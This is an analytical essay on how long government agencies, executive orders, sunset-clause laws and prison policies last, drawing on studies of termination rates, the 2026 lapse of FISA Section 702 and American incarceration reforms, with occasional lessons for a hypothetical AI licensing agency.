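In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the federal organizations that existed in 1923 with those of 1973. Only 27 of the 175 in the first group had disappeared, which is 15 percent in fifty years, or about a third of 1 percent a year.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objects that Kaufman's method misses the agencies most likely to be terminated. An office that opened in 1942 and closed in 1946 would appear in neither of Kaufman's lists. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may be safer than independent ones.

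Lewis followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's own article gives 62 percent. The agencies existed for a combined total of about 6,500 years, so an agency's average chance of ending in any year was just under 4 percent, more than ten times Kaufman's figure. At that rate, half of all new agencies would end within about 18 years.

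Both findings could be right. Kaufman studied organizations that had already survived until 1923, while Lewis studied only new ones, and agencies may be at much greater risk in their early decades. Lewis warns against assuming that older agencies were built to last, because we tend to remember the ones that still exist and forget others, such as the Grain Futures Administration. A new AI safety agency would belong in Lewis's group.

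### What raises the hazard

Agencies are in most danger when their opponents take power. In Lewis's data, an agency's yearly risk of being terminated is about 67 percent higher when the president is from a different party than the president who was in office at its creation, and about twice as high when one party controls both Congress and the presidency as when control is divided. The largest increase, 236 percent, comes when an agency created under one party's full control faces the full control of the other. An agency with a yearly risk of 2 percent would then face 6.7 percent, and its chance of ending within a four-year term would rise from 8 to 24 percent.

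Federal programs seem to follow a similar pattern. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) studied domestic programs created from 1971 onward and found that a program was more likely to end when the party make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created it.

James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers there also tended to close agencies their predecessors had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others, and the replacements for closed agencies performed no better. This fits poorly with Stigler's view that survival is a sign of efficiency. A high termination rate also doesn't necessarily mean that governments are correcting their mistakes, because the agencies they close may not be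 the ones that failed.

An agency's legal form also affects how long it lasts. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, which a president can undo without Congress. Agencies designed to be temporary ended at three to four times the rate of other agencies, so many of them did close, on schedule or later.

Recessions appear to matter less. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a hazard about 8 percent higher, so a recession that added four points would raise a hazard of 4 percent a year to only about 5.5 percent. Even this estimate is statistically weak. Wars raised the hazard to about two and a half times its peacetime level, because presidents reshuffle agencies to mobilize.

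Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend a major law if a divided coalition had passed it. They argue that a strong, unified coalition can protect its policy from later changes. The finding is a little surprising, because in gridlock models a compromise near the middle should be the hardest kind of law to change. However, an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Lawmakers who disagree may leave gaps that a later Congress has to fill, even if no one wants to repeal the law.

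### Policies that one person can revoke

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal officials. Any later president can revoke it with a signature, so veto points give it almost no protection. If veto points were the main reason policies last, executive orders should be short-lived.

Most executive orders survive, at least on paper. According to *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents alter earlier orders, presidents had revoked 31 percent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent. Half had never been changed. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017) reports that later presidents reversed far fewer, only 508 of the 4,244 orders issued from Truman to Obama, or 12 percent.

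The gap exists partly because the sources count different things. Lowande and Poznansky note in *Executive Action that Lasts* that one order President Reagan issued in 1986 revoked more than 360 others, about 23 percent of all the revocations in the dataset they examined. Nearly all of those orders were obsolete, so revoking them changed very little policy. Good Authority lists no more than 64 reversals for any president, so it can't have included all the orders Reagan revoked.

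It is also hard to say what makes a president revoke an order. Thrower (2017) studied this using survival analysis in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*. When Lowande and Poznansky corrected and reran the analysis, the estimated effects of most political influences could be positive, negative or negligible, depending on which other factors they controlled for. The most robust result was that presidents revoke more orders from predecessors they disagree with. Yet in Good Authority's count, presidents reversed only slightly more earlier orders after a change of party (an average of 7.8 a year) than when their own party had kept the White House (7.1).

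These results are easier to reconcile if most orders are routine and only a few are controversial. The controversial ones can change repeatedly. President Carter loosened Nixon's rules on government secrecy, Reagan tightened them and Clinton loosened them again. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted only until his successor took office.

Some policies therefore last even without the veto points. Somebody still has to want the policy gone and act to end it, and most orders never attract that much attention. This fits the explanation based on fading attention better than the one based on legal obstacles, though a routine order that nobody revokes may also be harmless.

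### What the counts miss

An agency can end while its work continues, and a simple count of closures would not show the difference. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the commission's remaining functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence around the same time, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines, by contrast, lost its staff and most of its functions.

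Lewis counts an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all change, even if many of its staff continue some of the same work. He agrees that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once the law authorizes it. The hazard of almost 4 percent a year therefore overstates how often the underlying policies end, perhaps by a lot. A company that needs a licence to train a large model would gain little if a different agency started issuing the licences.

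The opposite mistake is to count a law as surviving when much of it is no longer in force. Scheffler (2024) describes the "ghosts" of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded American health insurance. Congress and the courts have repealed or scaled back several of its most important provisions, some before they took effect. For example, a tax on expensive employer health plans was due to start in 2018, but Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019. Scheffler attributes such losses partly to trade-offs between getting the law enacted and making it last. Delaying an unpopular provision can help a bill pass, but it also gives opponents years to remove the provision before anyone depends on it.

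Even a formal repeal may not restore what came before. In 2015 President Obama recalled some kinds of military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles, from local police forces. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped much of it. The policy would appear in a survival record as lasting two years, although some of its effects were permanent.

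### How long a law with a sunset clause lasts

How much a sunset clause raises the hazard depends on how often legislators renew the law. If every renewal has the same chance of success, then

average life = length of term ÷ (1 − chance of renewal)

If a law expires every five years unless renewed, and has a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, it lasts 50 years on average (5 ÷ 0.1). With a 50 percent chance, the average falls to 10 years (5 ÷ 0.5).

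| Chance of renewal every five years | Average life | Chance of lasting more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | 0.1% |
| 80% | 25 years | 11% |
| 90% | 50 years | 35% |
| 95% | 100 years | 60% |

A few very long-lived laws pull up these averages. At a 90 percent renewal rate, slightly more than half of the laws are gone after 35 years. But a law with no sunset clause and a 2 percent chance of repeal each year also lasts 50 years on average, so a sunset clause may not achieve much if legislators renew the law almost automatically.

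The average also doesn't show whether a sunset clause ends bad laws and keeps good ones, which is what people usually want it to do. If legislators renew good laws 95 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent of the time, the good laws last 100 years on average and the bad ones about seven. If they renew both kinds 90 percent of the time, the clause ends good laws as readily as bad ones. The reasons renewals succeed or fail therefore matter a great deal.

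### The record of sunset clauses

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and most other states followed within a few years. Under these laws, the legislature reviews each agency before deciding whether to renew it. Texas, which still uses the system, usually gives an agency twelve years before its next review. The reviews have mostly led states to reorganize agencies or change their rules, and the agencies they closed were often minor boards. Several states later suspended or dropped the process because it took so much time. The laws did more to make legislators look at old agencies occasionally than to shrink government.

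An expiry date may not stop Congress from funding a program. National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* complains that programs often keep receiving money after their legal authorization lapses. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes, supports a bill to create a bipartisan commission that would review every federal program and recommend which to end.

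The federal ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, did end on schedule in September, 2004, when Congress didn't renew it. The sunset clause meant that supporters had to win a second vote in 2004, when their opponents controlled Congress. They have tried many times since to bring the ban back, without success.

Congress has usually kept temporary tax cuts past their expiry dates. The cuts of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2010, but Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent in January 2013. It did much the same in 2025 with the expiring personal tax cuts of 2017. Lawmakers had set these dates to get around Senate rules that make it hard to pass a bill by simple majority if it adds to long-run deficits, not because they wanted a review. By the time the cuts were due to expire, households were used to the lower rates, and letting the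 law lapse would have looked like a tax increase.

The gun ban and the tax cuts suggest that a sunset clause works mainly by changing which side has to win a vote. The clause did a lot to end the gun ban, which had well-organized opponents, but little to end the tax cuts, which millions of households would have noticed losing. A costly AI safety rule might be more like the gun ban, because the companies paying for it would know exactly when it expired, while the people it protected might not know it existed.

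### The surveillance law that lapsed in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was for years a good example of a law whose sunset clause never took effect. It lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders, and they also pick up messages from Americans. NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) explains that Congress has always given it an expiry date. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

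The next renewal failed. House Republicans tried and failed to pass a five-year extension of the law, which was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress then extended it by ten days, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported, and later until June. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029, but the Senate blocked the bill by voting 47 to 52 against taking it up. The House then rejected another short extension, 198 to 218, and the law lapsed on June 12.

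Many members of both parties had wanted to require a warrant for searching Americans' messages, but the immediate cause of the lapse was a dispute about an appointment. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* reports that Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Trump has since demanded that Congress pass his elections bill along with any renewal, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

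Texas had a similar fight in 2017. The lieutenant governor held up a routine bill to keep the state medical board and several other agencies open, because he wanted to force a special session on unrelated bills. The more necessary people think a law is, the more they will concede to renew it. A sunset clause on an essential AI safety rule would therefore give the rule's opponents, and anyone else who wanted a favor, a regular chance to bargain.

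Some of that bargaining can improve the law. The 2024 renewal added requirements for officials to approve, justify and record searches of Americans' messages. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has warned that Congress will pass "a very different 702" if renewal waits until 2027. Bargaining over renewal may therefore let critics change a law they could never have repealed.

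The lapse also didn't stop the surveillance. A special court approves the program for a year at a time. The law allows collection to continue until that approval runs out, even if the law itself has expired (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The current approval lasts until March 17, 2027. In November, the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

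That probably helps explain why Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found little urgency among lawmakers a month after the lapse. By late November they still hadn't renewed the law. Senator Mark Warner thought they could do so in 2026 only by attaching it to a larger bill, and Senator Dick Durbin doubted they could do it at all.

The drafters of an AI law with a sunset clause would face the same choice about existing approvals. If licences stay valid after the law expires, companies can keep working, but legislators feel less pressure to decide whether to renew it. If licences end with the law, the drafters also have to say whether companies may train models without one. Otherwise a missed deadline could leave companies unsure whether they may continue or must stop.

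## American imprisonment through two recessions

In the mid-1970s American prisons held about 250,000 people, or 120 for every 100,000 residents, a rate similar to those of Canada and Europe. By 2010 they held 1.6 million, or 510 per 100,000, according to Pfaff's *Cheap on Crime*, a review of two books about prisons and the economy. Legislators had lengthened sentences, required prison for lesser offenses and set harsher penalties for drug crimes. *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (National Research Council, 2014) reports that state spending on corrections, mostly prisons but also parole and probation, rose from $6.7 billion in 1985 to $53.2 billion in 2012, or from 1.9 to 3.3 percent of state budgets. After inflation, each prisoner cost about the same in 2008 as in 1980, so the real increase came almost entirely from holding more people.

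### What one more prisoner prevents

People in prison can't commit crimes outside. How much crime this prevents depends on whom the state locks up, because some offenders commit far more crimes than others. In a 1970s survey of California prisoners who had committed robberies, half admitted to about five robberies a year or fewer, but a tenth admitted to more than 100.

Frequent offenders are more likely to get caught eventually, so a state that keeps expanding its prisons mostly adds people who commit fewer crimes. Suppose a state has 1,000 offenders who each commit 50 crimes a year and many others who each commit two. If a prisoner costs $40,000 a year and the state imprisons the most active offenders first, each crime prevented costs $800 for the first 1,000 prisoners and $20,000 for the next 1,000.

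The National Research Council found evidence of this pattern. When the Netherlands raised sentences from two months to two years for people with ten or more convictions, crime fell a lot at first, but the effect shrank as courts applied the longer sentences to less serious offenders. The council also cites Johnson and Raphael, who estimated that each American prisoner prevented far fewer crimes between 1991 and 2004 than between 1978 and 1990.

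Very long sentences are especially inefficient, because people commit fewer crimes as they age. They also do little to deter others, who respond more to the chance of getting caught than to whether the sentence is 15 years or 20. The National Research Council concluded that the growth in imprisonment may have reduced crime, but probably not by much. A news release, *'US Should significantly reduce rate of incarceration,' says new report* (2014), went further, saying that the costs outweigh the benefits, but the council itself wrote that its findings don't lend themselves to such a simple calculation.

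Roodman did attempt the calculation in *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (2017). He was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded campaigns to reduce imprisonment and wanted to check that success wouldn't increase crime. Of about three dozen studies, he could rerun eight, and found serious statistical problems in seven. His best estimate is that, at current American levels, imprisoning slightly more people has no net effect on crime. Prison prevents crimes during the sentence but seems to make people commit more after release, and the two effects roughly cancel. This estimate applies only to modest changes, and Roodman doesn't suggest that a country could close its prisons without an increase in crime.

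He estimated that holding one person for a year costs society $92,000 in 2010 dollars. That includes $50,000 for the prisoner's lost freedom, $26,000 for running the prison (after subtracting the value of prisoners' food, housing and other services) and about $16,000 for lost earnings. If an extra year in prison prevents no crime, the full $92,000 is wasted.

### The case that prison still pays for itself

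Roodman also worked out the case most favorable to imprisonment, assuming that the threat of prison deters some crime and that time in prison doesn't make people more dangerous afterwards. Under those assumptions, a year of imprisonment prevents crime worth $27,000 or $92,000, depending mainly on the value of preventing a burglary. Adding up victims' losses gives about $1,700 per burglary, while surveys that ask people what they would pay to reduce crime give about $32,000.

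| | Value of crime prevented | Net benefit, counting all costs | Net benefit, ignoring lost freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's best estimate | $0 | −$92,000 | −$42,000 |
| Case for prison, low value on crime | $27,000 | −$65,000 | −$15,000 |
| Case for prison, high value on crime | $92,000 | $0 | +$50,000 |

Someone who uses the high value and thinks society owes convicted criminals nothing for their lost freedom could conclude that prison's benefits are more than twice its cost. Roodman's data can't show whether society owes them anything for that loss.

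Researchers have disagreed in the same way about real releases. Illinois released 21,000 prisoners early between 1980 and 1983. James Austin found that the prison savings exceeded the harm from the extra crimes. Mark Cohen used the same figures but put a higher cost on the harm to victims, and found the opposite. Hadar Aviram describes the dispute in *Talking About Money and Punishment*, a chapter of one of the books Pfaff reviews.

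Some studies also estimate that imprisonment reduces crime substantially. The economist Steven Levitt calculated in 1996 that a 1 percent increase in imprisonment lowers crime by about 0.4 percent or more, though other researchers have found no reduction. Roodman's own analysis suggests that when California cut its prison population in 2011, each prisoner-year avoided led to 6.7 more property crimes. That figure excludes any effect of prison on what people do after release.

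Newer work has mostly challenged his claim about those later effects. *Do longer prison sentences reduce crime?* compares Roodman's review with one from 2021 by Berger and colleagues at the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, which favors tough sentencing. Berger and colleagues found no strong evidence that longer sentences make people more likely to reoffend. Also in 2021, Evan Rose and Yotam Shem-Tov studied North Carolina's sentencing rules and found that incarceration reduced reoffending over the next three years, though each extra year served reduced it by less.

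Roodman's estimate of zero may therefore be too low. The case against the longest sentences, and against imprisoning people who commit few crimes, doesn't depend on his estimate.

### Waiting for the money to run out

In 2009 many reformers expected the recession to reduce imprisonment, which research had not done. *Prison Boom, Economic Bust* (Gordon 2009) quotes Nancy La Vigne of the Urban Institute, a research organization: "Americans are as punitive as they can afford to be."

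There was some evidence for this. *Crime, Cash, and Limited Options* (Spelman, 2009) compared state prison populations from 1977 to 2005 and found that they grew because of rising crime, tougher sentencing and enough state revenue to pay for the growth. A press release, *Research Studies Link State Revenues to Mass Incarceration* (Van Slyke, 2009), attributed the growth to available money and "not to public opinion, politics, or racism". That overstates the finding, since Spelman's list of causes includes sentencing policy and politics, though he ranks them below crime and state spending.

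But even if money made the growth possible, a shortage of money wouldn't necessarily reverse it. Gottschalk (2009), in *Money and mass incarceration*, pointed out that the incarceration rate had kept rising steeply through the three major downturns since the early 1980s. She argued from Spelman's evidence that only an enormous contraction would bring the rate down. Gottschalk (2010), in *Cell blocks & red ink*, added that the prison boom had begun in the 1970s, when states were desperately short of money. Early figures from the new recession were mixed. Between 2008 and 2009 the number of prisoners fell in 27 states and rose in 23, while the federal prison population grew by nearly 7 percent.

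Poorer states did change their laws more. Brown's *Foreclosing on Incarceration?* (2012) counted 223 changes to state corrections policy in 2009. About 43 percent of them reduced reliance on prison, for example by expanding early release or no longer sending people back to prison for breaking parole rules. New York and California each made eight such changes, and 20 of the 49 states in the analysis made none.

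Brown's model implies that a state with $1,000 more revenue per resident made about 40 percent fewer of these changes, other things being equal. (Each additional dollar reduced the number by 0.05 percent. The article attributes that reduction to a difference of about $1,850 and describes the effect as tiny.) The size of a state's deficit made no clear difference. States also made fewer changes if they had more Republican legislators or if more of their corrections money came from the federal government, which increased its support that year as part of the economic stimulus. Federal aid may have let some states put off a decision, as the war of attrition model predicts.

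Counting new laws is crude because one law may affect thousands of prisoners and another only a few. Kansas and Michigan had been working to reduce their prison populations for years but passed no such laws in 2009. In *Falling violent crime and budget deficits set the stage for shrinking*, Phelps and Pager (2016) examined imprisonment rates instead. States with little revenue relative to their debts in 2010 were more likely to reduce their imprisonment rates over the next three years, as were states where violent crime had fallen most.

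Enns and Shanks-Booth were more skeptical in *The Great Recession and State Criminal Justice Policy*. They found that states' spending on corrections tends to follow their economies, but they found no evidence that the 2008 recession caused this pattern. They attributed recent changes in spending and incarceration mainly to crime rates and to how much punishment the public wants.

Both findings could be right if weak finances affected which states cut first, while falling crime and milder public attitudes made cuts politically possible. The timing gives some support to Enns and Shanks-Booth. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, which funded their work, the number of state prisoners peaked in 2008, before the worst of the states' budget trouble, which Brown dates to 2009. State prison populations shrank by only a little over 3 percent between 2009 and 2013, after growing several times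 over in the previous decades.

### Four states after the 2001 recession

*Early 21st century penal reform* (Schoenfeld and Campbell, 2023) compares Illinois, Michigan, New Jersey and Pennsylvania between 2000 and 2006, a period that includes the milder recession of 2001. All four states had budget problems, crowded prisons and federal lawsuits, and in each the governor appointed officials who wanted to rely less on prison. Most legislators still didn't want to look soft on crime.

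Michigan and New Jersey reduced their prison populations anyway. Both states had reorganized their parole boards in ways that protected the boards from public and political pressure, so officials could release more people on parole and return fewer to prison for breaking parole rules. Officials in Illinois and Pennsylvania had less control over releases, and their prison populations kept growing.

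All four states had a financial motive to change course, but only two did, so the motive alone can't explain the difference. In those two, officials could act without a new law from the legislature, though four states are too few to rule out other explanations. A similar power might matter for an AI licensing rule. If a regulator could exempt low-risk models on its own authority, it could relieve most companies of a mistaken requirement while Congress still debated repeal.

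### Why the cost did not decide the matter

In most of the country, county prosecutors and local judges decide who goes to prison, but the state pays for the prisons. Suppose a prosecutor can ask for two years in state prison, at $30,000 a year, or for a year in the county jail followed by probation, at $35,000 in all. The jail sentence would save taxpayers $25,000, but it would cost the county $35,000, while the prison sentence would cost the county nothing. A state budget shortfall doesn't change that incentive, because the prosecutor answers to county voters and doesn't have to balance the state's budget. A recession may even give the prosecutor more reason to choose prison, since the county is short of money too.

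California's 2011 Realignment reform changed these incentives by making counties responsible for many lower-level offenders. *A Second Step Act for the States (and Counties, and Cities)* argues that the reform addressed structural causes of mass imprisonment that reformers often overlook.

State legislators have a reason to save money, but releasing prisoners saves much less at first than the usual figures suggest. Suppose a state spends $60,000 a year per prisoner, about what New York spent in 2010, and releases 2,000 people. At that rate, it would save $120 million a year. But $60,000 is the average cost, which includes guards, heating and repairs, and a prison with some empty beds needs nearly as much of these as a full one. The marginal cost is what the state stops spending when one prisoner leaves, mainly on food, clothing and medical care. If that is $15,000 a year, the state saves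 $30 million a year and keeps spending the other $90 million until it closes a building.

If the 2,000 people come from 20 prisons, each prison has 100 empty beds, and the state has to move prisoners between them before it can close any. That may take years, but most states have to balance their budgets every year. A state that closes a prison early may also have to keep repaying what it borrowed to build it. Prison Legal News' *Doing Borrowed Time* explains that in the 1980s and 1990s, states borrowed through revenue bonds when they couldn't fund new prisons from their operating budgets or get voters to approve the debt.

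Reducing the number of prisoners can eventually save money. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform group, found in *The Price of Prisons* that 13 states cut both their prison populations and their prison spending between 2010 and 2015. Roodman is therefore right to use average costs to judge whether the country should have fewer prisoners in the long run, but a legislator who has to close a deficit by June must use the marginal cost.

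Marginal cost also makes an existing prison easy to fill. When a bed is already available, the state in this example pays only $15,000 a year for another prisoner. This may help explain Spelman's finding that building prisons made later growth in the prison population possible but didn't cause it by itself.

Closing a prison saves most of the money, but it immediately hurts the staff and the surrounding town. If the closure saves $90 million a year in a state of 10 million people, the average resident gains $9 a year. Several hundred guards, cooks and nurses may lose their jobs, and local shops lose customers. In a recession the state needs the money more, but the workers are also less likely to find other jobs, so they have more reason to resist the closure.

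Many prison towns had few other employers. *Punishment is Purple* finds that racial and economic disadvantage predicted which towns got prisons during the boom. After Sayre, Oklahoma, opened a maximum-security prison, its city manager said there was "no more recession-proof form of economic development" (Shelden, *The Prison Industry*, 2010). The census also counts prisoners as residents of the place where they are held, which gives the other residents extra political weight. In Anamosa, Iowa, prisoners made up 96 percent of the people in one city council district.

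Prison officers' unions have lobbied for tough sentencing and against prison closures. California's union helped pay for the 1994 campaign for the state's three-strikes law, which set a minimum sentence of 25 years for a third serious offense. Private prison companies, which critics often blame too, held only about 7 percent of state prisoners in 2011, and Pfaff finds only a weak correlation between a state's use of them and the growth of its prison population. Prison staff and prison towns fit Coate and Morris's model well because they have built careers and local economies around the policy.

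The savings from releasing prisoners look small in a state budget when weighed against this opposition. In Brown's data for 2009, the average state spent 7 percent of its general fund on corrections and had a deficit of nearly 11 percent, so even abolishing the corrections system wouldn't have closed the gap. Releasing a tenth of all prisoners would save about 0.7 percent of the general fund in the long run. At first it would save less than 0.2 percent, if the marginal cost of a prisoner is a quarter of the average. To get these savings, a governor would have to risk being blamed if a released prisoner committed a notorious crime.

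A recession would put even less budget pressure on an AI licensing agency than on prisons. The agency's budget would be tiny, and companies and their customers would pay most of the cost of its rules. Companies short of money might lobby harder for relief, but legislators would save almost nothing by repealing the rules.

States can also cut prison spending without releasing anyone. Some reduced staff and rehabilitation programs, or charged prisoners for seeing a doctor. Gottschalk worries that arguments based on cost will lead to more of these measures, which make prisons harsher without reducing the number of prisoners.

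### What the recession did open up

Aviram argues that the financial crisis nonetheless changed how politicians could talk about prison. She calls this approach "humonetarianism", meaning arguments and policies that treat saving money as the main purpose of reform. A legislator could now propose releasing prisoners because they were expensive to keep, without expressing sympathy for them. Conservatives who wanted smaller government and liberals who thought sentences were unjust could vote for the same bill.

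Aviram doesn't attribute every change to the economy. Some reforms had begun before 2008, and the recession only made them easier to pass. Not every state became more lenient. Older research predicts that downturns lead to harsher punishment, perhaps because judges expect people without jobs to commit more crimes. A review of 44 studies, which Aviram discusses, found that prison populations tend to grow when unemployment is high, even after allowing for crime rates.

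Pfaff thinks the crisis mattered mainly because it gave politicians an excuse for reforms that some already favored. Prisons and jails account for only about 2 percent of all state and county spending, so budget pressure can't have forced politicians to act. If Pfaff is right, the reforms might survive an economic recovery, because the reasons for them were never mainly financial. But states also talked about prison reform after the technology bubble burst in 2000, and largely dropped the subject when the economy improved.

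Arguments about cost also worked better for some prisoners than for others. It is fairly easy to persuade voters not to pay $30,000 a year to lock up someone who broke a parole rule, and much harder when the prisoner is serving a long sentence for robbery or murder. Gottschalk argues that any large reduction in imprisonment has to include people convicted of violence, and Pfaff notes that almost no politician has been willing to admit this.

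## What prison reform changed and what it left in place

American imprisonment has fallen well below its peak, but most of the harsh sentencing laws behind the prison boom are still in force. The imprisonment rate peaked at 506 per 100,000 residents in 2007 and 2008, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Prisoners in 2019* (2020). The later figures in the table come from Mueller and Kluckow's *Prisoners in 2023* (2025).

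| End of year | Sentenced prisoners per 100,000 residents | Change from peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 and 2008 | 506 | – |
| 2016 | 450 | −11% |
| 2019 | 419 | −17% |
| 2020 | 357 | −29% |
| 2021 | 350 | −31% |
| 2023 | 360 | −29% |

More than 40 percent of the decline came in 2020, when the coronavirus led states to admit fewer people and release more. According to Davis Vanguard's *US Incarceration Rates Rise Again, Erasing Pandemic Decline* (2026), the Prison Policy Initiative, a research group that campaigns against mass imprisonment, warns that this drop won't last because no lasting policy change came with it. But by the end of 2023, the imprisonment rate had regained only 10 of the 69 points it had lost since 2019. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Jail Inmates in 2024* (2026) puts the average jail population at 667,700, 10 percent lower than in 2014, so states hadn't simply moved people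 into local jails.

Before the pandemic, imprisonment fell much more slowly than crime, even though at least 48 states had tried some reform meant to reduce imprisonment. Between 2007 and 2016, the rate of serious crime fell by 24.3 percent and the imprisonment rate by only 11.1 percent, according to Beckett, Beach and colleagues in *US Criminal Justice Policy and Practice in the Twenty-First Century*.

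### What the main reforms did

More than 30 states have passed Justice Reinvestment laws. Typically, outside analysts identify which groups are filling a state's prisons, the legislature reduces prison terms for low-level offenders, and the state spends some of the savings on treatment and supervision. Because so many states have passed these laws, researchers have few others to compare them with, and nobody can say with much confidence what the laws achieved.

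In *Bring It On*, Gottschalk argues this and similar programs produced "a lot of motion but no major movement". The number of people in prisons and jails fell by only about 77,000 between 2009 and 2013, and California, which a court had forced to act, accounted for more than 40 percent of the drop. The Justice Reinvestment laws may still have prevented some growth, since several states passed them when they expected to need new prisons.

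Officials can also weaken a reform when they carry it out. Mississippi passed a Justice Reinvestment law in 2014, and people on parole there can earn credits that shorten their supervision. Few receive them, according to WWNO's *Mississippi has the tools to keep its rising parole rates down* (2026). The state public defender, Andre de Gruy, says corrections officials deny the credits over any lapse because the law requires people to be "in compliance". Longer supervision gives people more time to break a rule and go back to prison. At the end of 2023, Mississippi had the highest imprisonment rate in the country, at 652 per 100,000 residents.

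Idaho passed a similar law in the same year. Boise State Public Radio's *Drug possession prison sentences surged over past 2 decades in Idaho* (2026) reports that the number of people losing their parole jumped around 2016, possibly because officers had become stricter about technical violations such as refusing a search. Two states with disappointing results aren't a fair sample of the whole program, but in both, the legislature couldn't easily control how parole officers used their judgment.

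California's changes were larger. The state passed Realignment in 2011 under a federal court order to reduce severe crowding. Many lower-level offenders now go to county jails instead of state prisons, so part of the drop in the state prison population was a transfer to jails. But California accounts for more than 30,000 people in the national decline that Gottschalk cites, counting both jails and prisons.

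Proposition 47, which California's voters approved in 2014, reduced drug possession and most thefts of up to $950 from felonies to misdemeanors. Within a few months the state's prison population had fallen below the court's limit, about a year before the deadline. Later studies mostly found no effect on violent crime, though some found an increase in theft.

The federal First Step Act of 2018 shortened some drug sentences, including those of people already in prison for older crack cocaine offenses, and lets many prisoners leave earlier if they complete programs. It released thousands of people early, but its effect on the size of the federal prison population is hard to detect. That population had already been falling by about 7,200 a year, from 215,866 in 2013 to 179,898 in 2018. It fell by 4,800 in 2019, the first full year under the act, and by 23,000 in 2020 because of the pandemic.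 The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026) reports 154,093 prisoners at the end of 2024, slightly more than four years earlier. The earlier decline might have stopped without the act, but federal prisons hold only about 12 percent of the country's prisoners, so no federal law could have reduced the national imprisonment rate by much.

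### Lighter penalties for some, heavier for others

Gottschalk calls the people who benefited from these reforms the "non, non, nons", meaning nonserious, nonviolent, non-sex offenders. Many state officials fiercely resisted applying even these modest changes to people already in prison.

Penalties for violence mostly stayed the same or rose. Christopher Seeds, whose research Beckett and colleagues discuss, found that many states made more crimes punishable by life without parole while easing drug penalties. Some states have also redefined selling drugs as a violent crime, which puts people whom reformers want to spare into a group that almost nobody defends.

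Reform limited to nonviolent offenders can't bring American imprisonment down to the level of similar countries. About 63 percent of state prisoners are serving time for violent crimes, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Incarceration rates are declining* (2026). At the end of 2023 the states held 318 prisoners per 100,000 residents. If they had released everyone except those serving time for violent crimes, they would still have held about 200 per 100,000 (318 × 0.63). England and Wales held 148 per 100,000, including people in jail, according to Beckett's *The Politics, Promise, and Peril of Criminal Justice Reform* (2018).

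### Reversals since 2024

In November 2024 Californians partly undid Proposition 47. About 68 percent voted for Proposition 36, which lets prosecutors again charge theft and drug possession as felonies if the person has earlier convictions. Oregon had gone further. From 2021 it punished possession of small amounts of drugs only with a fine, but in 2024 its legislature made possession a crime again.

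Police responded quickly. NPR's *2025 policing trend* (2026) reports an analysis by FWD.us, a group that campaigns for criminal justice reform. In 2025, arrests for possessing drugs other than marijuana rose by 2,205 in Oregon, or 39 percent, and by more than 14,000 in California. Nationally they rose by about 15,400, so these arrests seem to have fallen slightly overall in the other 48 states. FWD.us didn't have data on how many of those arrested went to jail or prison.

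Other governments have moved in the same direction. In 2024 Louisiana abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after July of that year, undoing much of its 2017 Justice Reinvestment package. In 2025 Congress permanently applied mandatory minimum sentences to trafficking in chemical relatives of fentanyl. Idaho passed more than 150 criminal justice bills between 2005 and 2025, most of which created new crimes or raised penalties, although reported crime was falling. In November 2026 Idaho lawmakers asked the legislature's evaluators when they could recommend changes.

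California and Oregon reversed their reforms much sooner than Freitas-Groff's results for typical referendums would suggest, probably because shoplifting and public drug use were constantly in the news. The reforms also created few defenders of the kind in Coate and Morris's model, since hardly anyone makes career or business decisions that depend on lighter sentences for drug possession. The people who gain most are those the police would otherwise have arrested, and they are poorly organized and often don't vote. Shops that lose stock to thieves are much better able to pay for a campaign.

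### Why imprisonment fell more slowly than crime

Michael Light and Jason Robey, whose study the University of Wisconsin–Madison article describes, divided the path to prison into stages:

prison admissions = crimes × arrests per crime × prison sentences per arrest

Between the early 2000s and 2019, prison admissions fell by 28 percent for violent crimes and 40 percent for property crimes. The chance that one of these crimes led to an arrest barely changed, and the chance that an arrest led to prison rose a little. Essentially all of the fall in admissions therefore came from a drop in crime.

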